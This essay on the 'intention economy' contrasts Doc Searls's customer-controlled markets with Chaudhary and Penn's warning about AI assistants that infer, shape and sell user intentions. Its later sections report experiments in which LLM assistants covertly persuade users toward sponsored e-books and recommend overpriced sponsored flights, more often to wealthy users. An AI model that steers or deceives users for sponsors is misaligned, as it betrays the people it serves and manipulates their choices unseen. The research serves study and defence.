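# The "intention economy" critique of AI assistants that steer user choices

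## Doc Searls's original intention economy: customers state what they want

The journalist Doc Searls coined the term "intention economy" in 2006 for a market in which customers state what they want, on their own terms, and sellers compete to supply it. In December 2024 Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, researchers at the University of Cambridge, used the term for something close to the opposite. They warned that AI assistants will infer what people are about to want, influence it, and sell access to it.

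Both ideas are reactions to the attention economy, the business of capturing people's attention and selling access to it, mostly to advertisers. Its best-known motto comes from Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, who wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the line in context, from an essay on the design of organizations. Simon wanted organizations to take in a lot of information and pass on only the relevant part, as Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy?* (2025) explains. The same scarcity lets anyone who holds people's attention charge advertisers for access to it.

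Much web advertising is sold through real-time bidding, an automated auction that runs as a page loads, for the right to show one person an advertisement. The site sends an exchange a few facts about the visitor (the page, the device, a rough location, perhaps an identifier from a cookie). Advertisers' software compares these with any data it holds on that person and bids, and the winner's advertisement appears a moment later. A bidder may know that the visitor read two reviews of espresso machines last week, but has to guess whether they still want one.

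Search advertising involves less guesswork, because the person has typed a query. Searls pointed out in an online discussion of his work, Newcomb and Lebkowsky's *Doc Searls* (2012), that most of Google's search advertising is "intention-based", since it responds to a deliberate act. But a query is usually only a few words long. Someone who discusses a purchase with a conversational AI assistant may well give their budget, the size of their kitchen, what was wrong with their last machine and which model they have nearly settled on. From their replies, the company that runs the assistant can also see which suggestion they rejected and which argument persuaded them. Each of these is an intent signal, meaning anything a person says or does that helps predict what they will choose. Searls wants customers to send such signals to sellers themselves, under conditions the customers set, whereas Chaudhary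 and Penn expect companies to collect them.

### Buyers who come ready-made

Searls wrote *The Intention Economy* for the magazine *Linux Journal* in March 2006, while attending eTech, a technology conference whose theme that year was the attention economy. He complained that the speakers saw the market only from the seller's side. He granted that Google had made advertising far more relevant than the old mass media had, but said most of it was still waste. A friend's Google campaign, for example, had produced a handful of clicks from about 100,000 showings.

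Searls's alternative starts with buyers who already exist. Someone going skiing in Utah needs a car, whether or not they see an advertisement for one. They would tell the whole car-rental market what they want: a four-wheel-drive SUV in Park City from 20 to 25 March, with no prepaid fuel and no insurance. They would also mention that they belong to three companies' loyalty schemes. Any company that wants the business could then make an offer. Sellers would have very little to infer, and the customer would have already ruled out the extras that a rental desk would otherwise try to sell. The request also has to reach every seller. A customer who can ask only inside one company's website is still shopping in what Searls calls a silo. He argued that such a market would have to run on open standards and free software because no company's platform could contain it.

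His 2012 book, *The Intention Economy: When Customers Take Charge*, developed this idea into a programme. Its introduction, *Free Markets Require Free Customers*, predicts that customers will tell vendors what they want, how, where and when they want it, and what they would like to pay, and that they will do so outside any vendor's system of control. The prediction rests on the thesis that free customers are worth more than captive ones, both to companies and to themselves. Customer Commons, a nonprofit that Searls co-founded, still describes this thesis as something it aims to prove.

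The tools for this are called vendor relationship management (VRM). Companies have long had customer relationship management (CRM) systems, databases of who their customers are, what they have bought and how to reach them, but customers have nothing equivalent. Each shop issues its own loyalty card and each website its own account. A shopper can have dozens of cards and key tags, according to *Implications*, a page from ProjectVRM, the Harvard-based project that Searls founded. With VRM, a customer who moves house would change her address only once, and every company she deals with would get the new one. In Searls and Lebkowsky's *Doc Searls* (2012), a later part of the same online discussion, Searls insisted that VRM is something the individual "has and does", so a seller cannot provide it.

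### One intentcast, step by step

The central VRM tool is intentcasting, in which customers announce to the market what they want to buy, without being tracked. Searls (2012) gave an example in *The Customer as a God*, a *Wall Street Journal* essay set in 2022. In it, you are about to give a dinner party, and your espresso machine has broken. You scan the code on the back with a hand-held device and tell the device aloud that the machine is broken and you need another, to rent or to buy.

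The device then sends out the intentcast, which contains only what sellers need to make an offer. They learn that somebody wants an espresso machine, but not who. Vendors you already have a trusted relationship with can see more. Offers arrive within a minute, and you compare them and pick a rental from a reputable firm that can also repair the old machine. The courier who brings the replacement takes the broken one away.

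The customer's request also bars the vendor from sharing her data or adding her to a mailing list. Software on both sides confirms the agreement automatically when her terms match the vendor's. These terms matter because delivery requires an address, so anonymity protects the customer only until she chooses a vendor. After that, her protection depends on what the vendor has agreed to.

ProjectVRM's *Intentcasting* compares intentcasting to a request for proposals, the document with which a business invites suppliers to bid, and describes some of how it would work. A "fourth party", an intermediary that works for the buyer, can carry her request and vouch for her. Someone looking for boots in size 9E could show that she is a real customer without yet giving her name, and could place the money in escrow to prove she has it. She should also be able to switch intermediaries, because otherwise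 the intermediary would become another silo that locks her in. ProjectVRM describes the shared protocols for routing requests to sellers and returning their answers as a primary challenge, and does not claim that any of this is in place yet.

### MyTerms and the personal agent

The matching of terms is the part of Searls's intention economy that has advanced furthest. An early attempt was Do Not Track, a browser signal asking websites not to track the user. In 2012 Searls hoped it would open a dialogue between customers and sites, but nearly every site ignored it. In ProjectVRM's *Digital Omnibus Article 88b needs to be about contract, not just consent*, he concludes that polite requests fail and only a contract will work.

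Searls's idea led to MyTerms, the nickname of IEEE 7012, a technical standard from the engineering association that also standardized Wi-Fi. IEEE approved the project in December 2017 and published the standard in January 2026, with Searls as chair of the working group (IEEE, 2026). The individual is the first party. Her software points to one or more standard agreements on a list that a neutral, non-business body keeps, much as an artist picks a Creative Commons licence. The website, app or AI agent on the other side accepts one of them or none, because the standard excludes negotiation over the terms. If it accepts, both sides sign electronically and keep matching records that either can produce in a dispute.

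InfoQ's *MyTerms* (2026) lists sample agreements ranging from "service delivery only" to one-off contributions of data, including "sharing intent data." So Searls's intention economy also allows intent data to be shared, and perhaps sold, provided the person it comes from sets the conditions. At the standard's launch in London, Dan Leninger of Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization, described how a purchase could work this way. A shopper looking for an appliance gives a recommendation system her privacy terms, maximum price and latest delivery date, and it shows her only shops that have accepted the terms.

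That is still a scenario. In April 2026, Searls appealed in *The Biggest Thing* for someone to write plugins that would let browsers offer terms and websites accept them. By July, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's protocols, had declined a request for a session on a MyTerms protocol, according to the record of Curtis (2026), *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)*. A draft provision of European law, Article 88b, might have given websites a reason to accept such terms, since it would have obliged them to respect machine-readable privacy choices. But the presidency of the EU Council removed it from its compromise text in June, as Searls (2026) reports in *Hey Europe*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position in September.

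It is also unclear how much a contract would help a single customer. Solove (2026), in *Privacy as Contract?*, summarizes an article he wrote with Woodrow Hartzog, which finds that contract law has rarely helped people when a company misused their data in breach of its own privacy notice. This is partly because nobody is sure whether a privacy notice is a contract. An agreement with two signatures and two matching records would remove that doubt, but someone would still have to notice the breach and think it worth a lawsuit.

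Searls's other hope is the personal agent, an AI agent owned and operated by the person it acts for. He made the case for it in April 2026 on the ProjectVRM blog, starting from a remark by the commentator Simon Taylor. An agent that enters a market with a clear mandate (what to buy, at what price and within what limits) has no attention for advertisers to capture, and it makes their systems for guessing what people want unnecessary. Such an agent could also send out intentcasts continuously.

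In Searls's view, today's assistants do not qualify because they run inside the systems of very large companies "whose interests may diverge from ours". He calls them, at best, "friendly suction cups on the tentacles of giants". He accepts that many of them are useful, but he objects to who controls them, and a better model would not change that. He does allow that people may rent the underlying AI model from one of these companies and run the agent in an environment of their own. This complicates his argument, because owning the agent keeps the customer's records out of the company's hands, but if the company trained the model to favour certain products, the customer's agent will favour them too.

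### Would it work?

Don Marti, who had taken part in the mailing-list discussions behind the book, read it in June 2012 and asked whether the idea was bogus. His first doubt was about unplanned purchases. In *The Intention Economy*, Marti (2012) imagines going to Fry's, an electronics store, for a hard drive. The drives are at the back, so he has to carry his past other tempting products to reach the till. The store probably breaks even on the drive and makes its money on whatever else he picks up, so a retailer that sold people only what they had meant to buy might go broke.

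He also thinks that sellers want to sort customers by what they will pay, and won't trust the customers' own account of it. Such sorting can benefit both sides. In Marti's example, a boat trip costs $50 to run, four passengers would pay $10 each and six would pay $4. A single fare of either $10 or $4 brings in only $40, so the captain doesn't run the trip. If he can charge the first group $9 and the second $3, he takes in $54, and everybody sails for a dollar less than they were prepared to pay. (Marti puts the profit at $7, but it comes to $4.) But the captain has to know which group each passenger belongs to, and passengers who can describe themselves will say they belong to the $4 group.

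A buyer who states what she wants may also weaken her bargaining position, since whoever knows more tends to get the better deal. A half-interested window-shopper might get a lower price than a buyer who announces that she really needs something. Searls's design partly addresses this by keeping the buyer anonymous and having several sellers bid against one another. But one of ProjectVRM's examples is a request for a twin stroller in Glasgow within three hours. Few shops can meet that deadline, and they would all know that the buyer is desperate. ProjectVRM also proposes that buyers state how much they are willing to pay, which would tell sellers even more.

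Searls's favourite evidence that business can do without manipulation is the grocery chain Trader Joe's, which has no loyalty programme, coupons or discounts and finds out what customers want by talking to them in the store. The example shows that a retailer can thrive without tracking people, but it doesn't answer the point about Fry's, because shoppers at Trader Joe's still walk past the shelves. Marti called the book solid but optimistic. He thought its vision would come true if people took more trouble to match their spending to their intentions, browsers protected privacy better, and independent online forums grew strong enough to expose confusing prices.

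Another worry is that people don't reliably report what they want. In the discussion that Newcomb and Lebkowsky hosted, a participant named Michael Berch argued that companies do better to study what customers do than what they say. Searls asked why companies couldn't study both. Berch replied that the two will conflict. For example, someone might ask not to see ads for hair products when the record shows that she buys such products, often after clicking on ads for them. Searls answered that she has the right to refuse the ads whatever she has bought before. This is convincing as a claim about her rights, but less so as a prediction of what a shop will do with the conflicting evidence.

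The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes observes that many of our intentions in everyday commerce are tacit; our clothes, for example, signal how we would like other people to treat us. Searls's plan depends on people stating these intentions explicitly, which Downes thinks we probably can't do well. Searls partly agrees. ProjectVRM holds that "in the digital world there is no tacit", so agreements must become explicit. That works for privacy terms, where the customer only has to choose from a short list, and for a rental car. It works much less well for a present for one's father, or for any purchase where people find out what they want by looking at what is available. An assistant might draw out such wishes in conversation, which gives customers a good reason to want a personal agent and companies an equally good reason to want to hold that conversation themselves.

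Searls acknowledges that intentcasting as he first imagined it has not taken off, though Craigslist, TaskRabbit, Thumbtack and a few other services model some of what he had in mind. ProjectVRM's *On Intentcasting* (2024) blames business habits that make it hard to see customers as equals, along with investment in customer independence that "rounds to nil". Marti's explanation, that sellers would have to give up the money they earn from impulse and confusion, seems stronger because it accounts for those habits. By May 2025 Searls was hopeful again. ProjectVRM (2025) named four ways to reach the intention economy, including MyTerms, personal AI and a Visa programme for AI agents that shop, which he expected to make intentcasting happen "in a big way".

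In an essay dated January 2026, for a collection on human resilience in the age of AI, Searls (2026) wrote about the espresso machine again. "In retrospect, I was wrong," he said of the *Wall Street Journal* piece; the economy it described "still hasn't happened". He remains sure that it will, and he thinks personal AI is as inevitable as personal computing was in 1976, but he does not expect to see either prediction come true in his lifetime.

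## Chaudhary and Penn's argument: intentions inferred, shaped and sold

In *Beware the Intention Economy*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* on 30 December 2024, Chaudhary and Penn describe a digital marketplace where companies collect, influence and sell signals of what people intend to do. They expect the companies that run AI assistants to learn what customers want by talking to them, before customers get the tools Searls is still waiting for, which would let them tell the market themselves.

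Chaudhary and Penn expect this market to involve competition, at least initially, among established technology companies, which already have the computing power and data to race for an early lead in persuasive technology. They also expect the sale of data about explicit and implicit intent, at a depth they call "hitherto unreachable". Companies would use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to flatter each user and influence their emotions in a style fitted to them, while sorting what the user says into ever finer categories. Flattery matters because people tell more to a listener they like. The education researcher Punya Mishra, who takes up the argument in *The Hammer Shapes the Mind* (2025), writes that designers exploit our social instincts by building systems that simulate care, which he calls "artificial intimacy".

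### A bid on a possible future

Chaudhary and Penn use a cinema ticket as their example, in a passage that the economist Timothy Taylor quotes on his blog Conversable Economist. Advertisers can already buy people's present attention through real-time bidding, or their future attention by renting a billboard for next month. With an AI assistant, they could also bid in the present, and the winner's message might be "Have you thought about seeing Spiderman tonight?" This would work roughly like today's auctions, except that the ad would be a sentence instead of a banner. Advertisers could also bid on a possible future, in which case the assistant would recall that the user mentioned feeling overworked and offer to book "that movie ticket we'd talked about".

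To make this offer, the assistant must have kept two earlier remarks, one about the film and one about work, and combined them when the user was likely to say yes. The cinema pays for the offer to be made if this person, who has shown an interest in the film, ever sounds tired, whereas with a billboard it would pay for a place and a date. The assistant would also tailor its wording to the user. Chaudhary and Penn list cadence, politics, vocabulary, age, gender and taste for flattery among the things an LLM could draw on at low cost.

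It is unclear what the cinema is paying for. Chaudhary and Penn define the market as one for signals of intent, which suggests that data is sold. In the example, though, the cinema may learn nothing about the user, because the company behind the assistant can keep the transcript and sell only the chance to act on it. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the paper, Penn speaks of people who "target, steer, and sell human intentions", and Chaudhary of companies that will "sell our desires". The two kinds of sale call for different remedies, since a ban on passing on personal data would stop the sale of transcripts but not the cinema's bid.

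### Five claims

The argument as a whole needs five claims:

1. Assistants draw out more intimate signals than browsing does.
2. Models can use these signals to infer what people intend and to forecast what they will intend.
3. Assistants can change those intentions.
4. Companies will sell the signals, or the chance to act on them.
5. The result harms personal autonomy, elections, the press and market competition.

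Several of these claims can be false while the others are true. An assistant can steer people without forecasting anything. A travel assistant that always lists its sponsor's hotel first will probably fill rooms even if it holds no data on its users. If assistants forecast well but can't change anybody's mind, companies can still sell the forecasts, and users lose privacy but keep their own intentions. Companies can even sell bad forecasts if advertisers believe they are good. And an assistant can steer people without an outside buyer, for instance to sell its own company's products.

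The harms also arise in different ways. Assistants damage autonomy mainly by changing what people want, but they can damage competition without persuading anyone. If shoppers buy what the assistant suggests, and a few companies run all the assistants, shoppers won't see a seller that can't pay to be suggested. The press can suffer without any trade in intentions, because readers who already have an answer don't need to visit the site it came from. According to *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects*, an essay from the Shorenstein Center, a Harvard research centre on media and politics, major publishers lost 50% of their traffic when Google moved to AI overviews.

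Chaudhary and Penn's argument makes its biggest leap when it extends to elections. They mention choosing a political candidate alongside choosing a hotel, but many voters choose out of years of loyalty, which few hotel guests have. Penn himself is cautious, saying that we "should start to consider" the likely impact on elections, the press and competition, and accepting that the developments are not necessarily bad.

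### What the companies meant by "intent"

Chaudhary and Penn cite statements and products from large technology companies as evidence that this market is coming. Most involve the word "intent" or "intention", but the companies mean quite different things by it.

The Cambridge announcement quotes *Data Partnerships*, a 2023 post in which OpenAI asked for "data that expresses human intention… across any language, topic, and format". The quotation omits OpenAI's explanation, "e.g., long-form writing or conversations rather than disconnected snippets". OpenAI wanted large bodies of text and other material for training its models, and its examples were a project to improve GPT-4's Icelandic and a partnership with a nonprofit that opens up access to legal documents. It added that it was not seeking sensitive or personal information. OpenAI also wrote that AI learns about people and "our motivations"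 from its training data, so a model trained on such material may well get better at understanding its users, but the post contains nothing about predicting what anyone will buy.

Apple uses the word as a technical term. Apple's *App intents* defines an "app intent" as something an app can do, such as play a song, expressed in a form that Siri and the rest of the system can use. The announcement calls the framework new in 2024, but Apple was presenting it to developers in 2022. Even so, Apple's system comes closer to forecasting people's behaviour than OpenAI's request does. Apple's *Donations and discovery* asks developers to "donate" a matching intent to the system whenever someone does something in their app, so that the system can predict what the person will do later. If someone asks for the weather every morning, the phone might start to suggest it. In the version Apple presented in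 2021, which WWDC Notes' *Donate intents and expand your app’s presence* summarizes, all the learning happens on the device, so Apple doesn't need to collect the forecasts, let alone sell them.

The announcement also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spoken of using LLMs to figure out intention and desire. In a later conversation at the Milken Institute (2026), Huang said that people will mostly use computers by "giving the computer your intention". His examples were asking a question and wanting to do something. In that conversation, at least, he used "intention" to mean a request that the user makes knowingly.

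Shopify's director of product said at a conference in 2023 that chatbots were coming in "to explicitly get the user's intent". "Explicitly" sounds more like asking people than guessing, and Searls would have little objection to asking. Miqdad Jaffer, who held that title when MIT Sloan Management Review interviewed him, talked mostly about tools for merchants, such as software that drafts product descriptions but leaves the final say to them. His answer to a question at the end of the interview is better evidence for Chaudhary and Penn's argument than the conference remark. Asked what he wished AI could do, he said he wanted it to combine voice and facial expressions to reach the meaning "that words can't do by themselves".

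Meta's *Intentonomy* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of 14,455 stock photographs from the website Unsplash, labelled with motives from a list of 28, such as being in love or appreciating architecture. Crowdworkers imagined wanting to post one of the pictures on Instagram, then picked out other pictures that clearly expressed a different motive. A single expert labelled the pictures used for testing. The labels therefore record what a viewer thinks a picture is for. The researchers did not ask the photographers about their motives or check what anyone did next.

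The best model scored about 31 out of 100 on macro F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses and weights every motive equally. Random guessing scored about 7. On the ten motives the researchers classed as hard, the model scored only 16.5, though image models have improved a great deal since. One result does fit the claim that established companies have a head start. The researchers raised an image-only model's score slightly, from 28.9 to 30.3, by matching the stock photos with similar Instagram pictures and borrowing their hashtags, a method few outsiders could have tried.

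*COINBench*, a more relevant test from March 2026, uses more than 200,000 discussions of over 1,400 products to measure how well LLMs understand what consumers want. It finds that even the most advanced models it tested "struggle with deep and broad intent understanding". But it tests how well they understand consumers as a group. An assistant may have months of conversation with one person and can ask them what they want, so the result doesn't establish how well it could predict that person's choices.

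The strongest example is CICERO, Meta's AI for the board game Diplomacy, because it is the only one that involves persuasion. Diplomacy players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so they have to guess what the others intend and persuade them to change their plans. Chaudhary notes reports that CICERO plays at human level, which supports the claims that models can infer intentions and change them. However, the game has fixed rules and one clear aim, and its players expect manipulation. Someone planning a holiday has vaguer aims and less reason to be on guard, which probably makes them harder to predict but easier to persuade.

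None of these items shows a company selling intent signals. Chaudhary instead argues from motive, saying that because the companies already sell our attention, forecasting our intentions and selling our desires is "the logical next step". That is a reasonable guess about companies that depend on advertising, but a weaker one about Apple or Nvidia, which mostly sell hardware. Chaudhary and Penn conceded that, when they published, the intention economy was "more aspiration than reality".

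### What people want to want

Chaudhary and Penn's most ambitious claim is that LLMs intervene in what users want and also in "what they want to want." The phrase comes from James Williams, a former Google strategist who turned to philosophy, in his 2018 book *Stand Out of Our Light*. The idea owes most to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished ordinary desires from desires about one's own desires. Wanting a slice of cake is a first-order desire, and wanting to want less sugar is a second-order desire. Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who craves a drug and wishes he didn't. When he takes the drug, he does something he wants to do, yet he feels moved by a force other than his own will.

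To see the difference this makes, suppose that on Thursday an assistant offers the same cinema ticket to three tired people. Anna said on Monday that she wanted to see the film and asked for a reminder on a free evening. Ben wants to see it too, but he has said he is trying to stop wanting to go out on weeknights because he can't cope the next day, and the assistant's records show that he gives in when he is tired. Carla had never thought about the film until Monday, when the assistant brought it up on behalf of the distributor and she replied politely that it sounded fun.

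The assistant serves an intention Anna already had. It exploits a desire Ben really has, when he is least able to act on his wish to be rid of it. It creates Carla's intention, then presents it to her as something "we'd talked about". All three read the same words on Thursday, so an investigator could not distinguish the cases from that message alone and would also need Monday's conversations and, for Carla, a record of the bid.

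Carla's is the hard case because she may love the film. People often pick up wants from friends and critics, and a friend who talked her into going would have done her a favour. The assistant's suggestion is different because somebody paid for it and she doesn't know. One test is whether she would stand by the desire if she learned where it came from. If she wouldn't mind, the harm is small, but if she would feel used, the assistant has bypassed her judgement.

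That test fails in the case Williams's phrase literally describes. Suppose the assistant spends months persuading Ben that people who ration their evenings are joyless, until he agrees. Now he wants to go out and is glad that he wants to. Asking whether he approves of his desires doesn't help, because the assistant has changed what he approves of.

This would influence Ben much more deeply than selling him a ticket, and the cinema example doesn't require it. The cinema gets its money if Ben gives in once. It has little reason to pay for months of work on his character, since every other cinema in town would share the benefit. The company that runs the assistant might have a reason if it took a cut of everything he booked.

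### Hidden persuaders

Taylor is "only partially persuaded" that any of this is fundamentally new. He points to *The Hidden Persuaders*, the journalist Vance Packard's 1957 book on how businesses and politicians manipulate people's wants. Much of the book covers motivational research, in which psychologists interviewed consumers at length to uncover motives the consumers didn't recognize. So researchers were already inferring hidden wants from conversation and selling the results about seventy years ago.

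Chaudhary and Penn accept that some of what they describe sounds like better-targeted advertising. They answer, as quoted by Conversable Economist, that companies could now act on and sell "a higher order of user intentionality than that seen in the attention economy". If "higher order" means desires about desires, this is a weak answer, because the attention economy already involved those. Williams's book about it came out years before ChatGPT, and diet advertisements have long played on people's wish to have different appetites. The answer holds up better on a more modest reading, based on Chaudhary and Penn's description of the intention economy as the attention economy "plotted in time". On this reading, companies would connect how people pay attention and communicate with the choices they end up making. They could then target a plan as it develops over days or weeks, whereas a banner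 advertisement gets one moment.

Taylor makes much of the case for novelty himself. Personalized messages could draw on far more data, use language that has worked on a person and on people like them, and keep adapting to the person's responses. The researchers Packard described interviewed a sample of consumers, and agencies then made one campaign for everybody. An assistant can question each user, adjust the pitch as they answer and complete the purchase in the same conversation. Salespeople have long done this, but they couldn't do it cheaply for millions of people or remember what each had said last month.

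John Naughton is more impressed than Taylor. In his *Observer* column *Big tech profited from our attention* (2026), he calls the paper the most interesting answer he has seen to the question of what might replace the attention economy. He worries most about how freely people talk to chatbots, whose sycophantic style encourages it. He cites a 2015 finding by David Stillwell and colleagues that digital footprints give a more accurate picture of someone's personality than their friends and family can, and he thinks conversations reveal far more. He also invites readers to ask ChatGPT for a profile of themselves. The result may be unsettling, but it is a poor test because people readily accept vague, flattering descriptions as accurate. Even a perfect personality profile wouldn't let the cinema predict who will want a ticket on Thursday.

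The Shorenstein Center essay extends the idea from people's intentions to the curiosity that precedes them. Its author suggests that assistants with lasting memory could build a "curiosity graph", a map of how a person's questions change over time. Advertisers might then bid to influence the next question, for example by paying to make somebody curious about sustainable high-end footwear before she realizes she needs new shoes. The author also imagines futures and swaps on people's curiosity, but admits that these are probably too speculative and that the whole thing "might never arrive in this form".

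The evidence for it is thin. One of the author's three signs is the growth of prediction markets, which mostly let people bet on public events, and another is a pattern in the author's own chat history. But the point about questions is good, because people who can check a doubtful answer elsewhere still can't look up questions that never occurred to them. The author imagines campaigns in the 2028 US presidential election realizing that shaping what voters ask an assistant could be more powerful than controlling what they read.

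### Where the intention comes from

Chaudhary and Penn disagree with Searls most deeply about when an intention forms. In Searls's examples the intention comes first, as when a customer who already wants another espresso machine speaks to her device. Chaudhary and Penn think it may form during the conversation. The Cambridge announcement describes companies buying "developing" intentions before people have made up their minds. Strictly speaking, the person at that stage has only some likelihood of forming an intention, and the buyer is paying for a chance to raise that likelihood.

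Who is right depends largely on the purchase. Someone whose espresso machine has broken mostly knows what she wants before she consults an assistant. Someone who wants to do something nice at the weekend has decided almost nothing, so whatever she consults will influence what she ends up wanting. A personal agent that takes no money from sellers would be a better adviser than one that does, but its suggestions would shape her wishes too. Searls's other tools are useful only once she knows what she wants. She can send an intentcast that meets all his conditions and still be asking for something that a company's assistant had already talked her into.

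## Steering: what experiments show about sponsored recommendations

An assistant steers a user when it changes what they choose in favour of a third party or the platform, compared with what they would have chosen without the intervention. The comparison is the hard part, because nobody can watch the same person make the same decision twice, once with the sales talk and once without. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, write it as a formula:

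ATE(π; u, c) = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the context, such as the conversation so far. P is the probability that the assistant recommends x or that the user selects it. π is the commercial intervention, such as an instruction to favour a sponsor, and ∅ means no intervention. "Do" comes from causal inference and means that somebody imposes the intervention, as an experimenter would. Observing who saw an advertisement isn't enough to measure its effect, because a company may show its running shoes mostly to runners, who would have bought them anyway.

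ATE stands for average treatment effect. Experimenters randomly assign many people to one version or the other and compare the averages. If 30% of users book a hotel when the assistant pushes it and 10% do when it doesn't, the effect is 20 percentage points. The formula applies to both what the assistant recommends and what users select, but an assistant can recommend a hotel without persuading anyone to book it. Only a change in what users select counts as steering here, and several of the experiments below measured only recommendations.

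Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers:

1. **Product mention.** The assistant names a particular product.
2. **Framing.** It favours a category or a way of seeing the problem, for instance by answering a question about tiredness with talk of vitamin deficiency because supplement makers have paid.
3. **Redirection of behaviour.** It changes what the user does next, or which travel site it searches on their behalf.
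4. **Preference shaping.** Over many conversations, it changes what the user wants.

The cinema's bid for a tired customer mostly involves the first tier. Chaudhary and Penn's claim about what people "want to want" belongs to the fourth, where the intervention changes the user's preferences, u, so that the eventual purchase matches them perfectly. Qiu and Mei find little direct evidence of companies doing this. Nearly all the experiments on sponsored recommendations concern the first tier, along with some framing.

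### Selling e-books

The most informative experiment so far is by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software randomly selected one in five of the titles shown to them and marked these as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

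One group used an ordinary search engine that put the sponsored books at the top of each page. The other four groups talked to an assistant running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek v3.2. In the first chat group, the assistant showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In the second, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose them. The third group got the same persuasion, but people were warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those products. In the fourth, the researchers told the assistant to persuade people without letting them notice.

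| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Points above the 20% expected by chance | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.4 | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 6.8 | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 41.2 | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.5 | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 20.7 | 9.5% |

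Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought the assistant had promoted, and their detection score is the share of those books that it had promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias received a zero, and most participants scored zero. With open persuasion, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the assistant had promoted. The five models were about equally good at selling.

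Labels and a warning lowered sales of sponsored books by 5.7 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The effect may have been small because a label on the sponsored book doesn't show readers that the assistant has played down the others. In the transcripts, the models praised sponsored books lavishly, but the best predictors of a sale were caveats about the other books and flat, unappealing descriptions of them. These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics.

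When the models concealed their steering, they mostly stopped giving rival books flat descriptions, made fewer personal pitches, and steered about half as many people. That was still a lot of people, and fewer than one in six of them noticed any bias.

### Compared with what?

Salvi and colleagues' headline finding is that persuasion nearly triples the rate at which people choose sponsored products, from 22.4% with search placement to 61.2%, a rise of 38.8 percentage points. The rise is 34.4 points compared with a chat that only listed sponsored books first, and 41.2 points compared with chance.

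Each of these figures suits a different question. For someone choosing between an assistant and a shop's search box, the relevant figure is 38.8. For a regulator who wants to know what an instruction to persuade adds, it is 34.4, because the two chat groups otherwise used the same interface. The figure closest to Qiu and Mei's formula is 41.2. The researchers ran no group without any promotion, but because they assigned sponsorship at random, about 20% of people should have picked a sponsored book anyway. The choice of baseline also affects whether listing sponsored books first in a chat appears to work, since people who saw such lists picked sponsored books clearly more often than chance would predict, but not clearly more often than people who used search.

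The baseline is much harder to find outside an experiment, because sponsored products aren't chosen at random. If half of an assistant's users would have bought the sponsor's headphones anyway, a 61% share means only 11 percentage points of steering. Salvi and colleagues think a real advertiser could steer more people than their experiment did, by matching products to users. That seems likely, but good matching would also raise the number of people who would have bought the product anyway. The company that runs the assistant could separate steering from existing demand by withholding the promotion from a random group of users, but an outsider who sees only the sales could not.

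### A dollar for the book

Participants could then swap their book for one dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion had produced "genuine conviction".

A more mundane explanation is that people didn't care much about any of the books, so a gap in conviction between the groups would have been hard to detect. This seems likely because the books cost $7.40 on average, yet most people in every group preferred a dollar.

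The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each persuasion group, compared with 3.2 points in the other chat group and an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. If about 35% had kept it at first, 5 points is one in seven of them. This resembles testing whether Carla would stand by her wish to see the film once she learned who had paid for it. Most people stood by their choice, though they were only choosing an e-book. The group with labels changed their minds as often as the others, so they had apparently not taken in the warning.

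The experiment shows what an assistant can do when someone instructs it to sell. It doesn't show that companies give such instructions, or that the same tactics would work for selling a mortgage. It also covers only one choice in a session of about eleven minutes, so it can't establish whether anyone's tastes changed.

### A milder push, and a defence

Some models recommend sponsored products with much less prompting. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which a travel assistant learns from its instructions that its website has sponsorship deals with certain airlines. A user who wants to fly to Mumbai can take a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or one with a comparable schedule for $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) recommended the expensive flight in 46.9% of trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53%.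 The study didn't test the models without a sponsor, but an honest assistant would presumably almost never recommend a comparable flight at twice the price.

These rates are rough. The researchers used AI models to classify the replies, and the 46.9% would have been 71% with a different classifier. The experiment also had no human users, so it measured recommendations but not how many people would have paid.

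In one result that bears directly on intent signals, GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations varied with the user's wealth but hardly at all with the site's commission. When the researchers varied both, the model recommended the sponsored flight in 10 to 15% of trials to users with $500, and in about 90% to users with $200,000. This can be read as using customer information to select whom to overcharge or, more charitably, to identify who wouldn't mind the higher price.

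Users can defend against sponsored recommendations with a prompt of about thirty tokens, the word fragments that models process. The prompt asks the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With it, sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the two OpenAI models, although the rate for one small IBM model was 8%. By comparison, when the operator instructed GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its rate fell from 45% to 26%.

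The paper's title credits the table, but the request also includes a rule to pick the cheapest option. Another prompt that gave the rule without a table did nearly as well, leaving 2.4% among the open-weight models, so the rule probably accounts for most of the effect. It helps people who know what they want well enough to write it down, much like the customer in Searls's examples. It is less useful for choosing a novel, because no column in a table can show which one you'll enjoy. Both flights were also already in the prompt, and a table can't protect a user from an assistant that leaves out the best flight.

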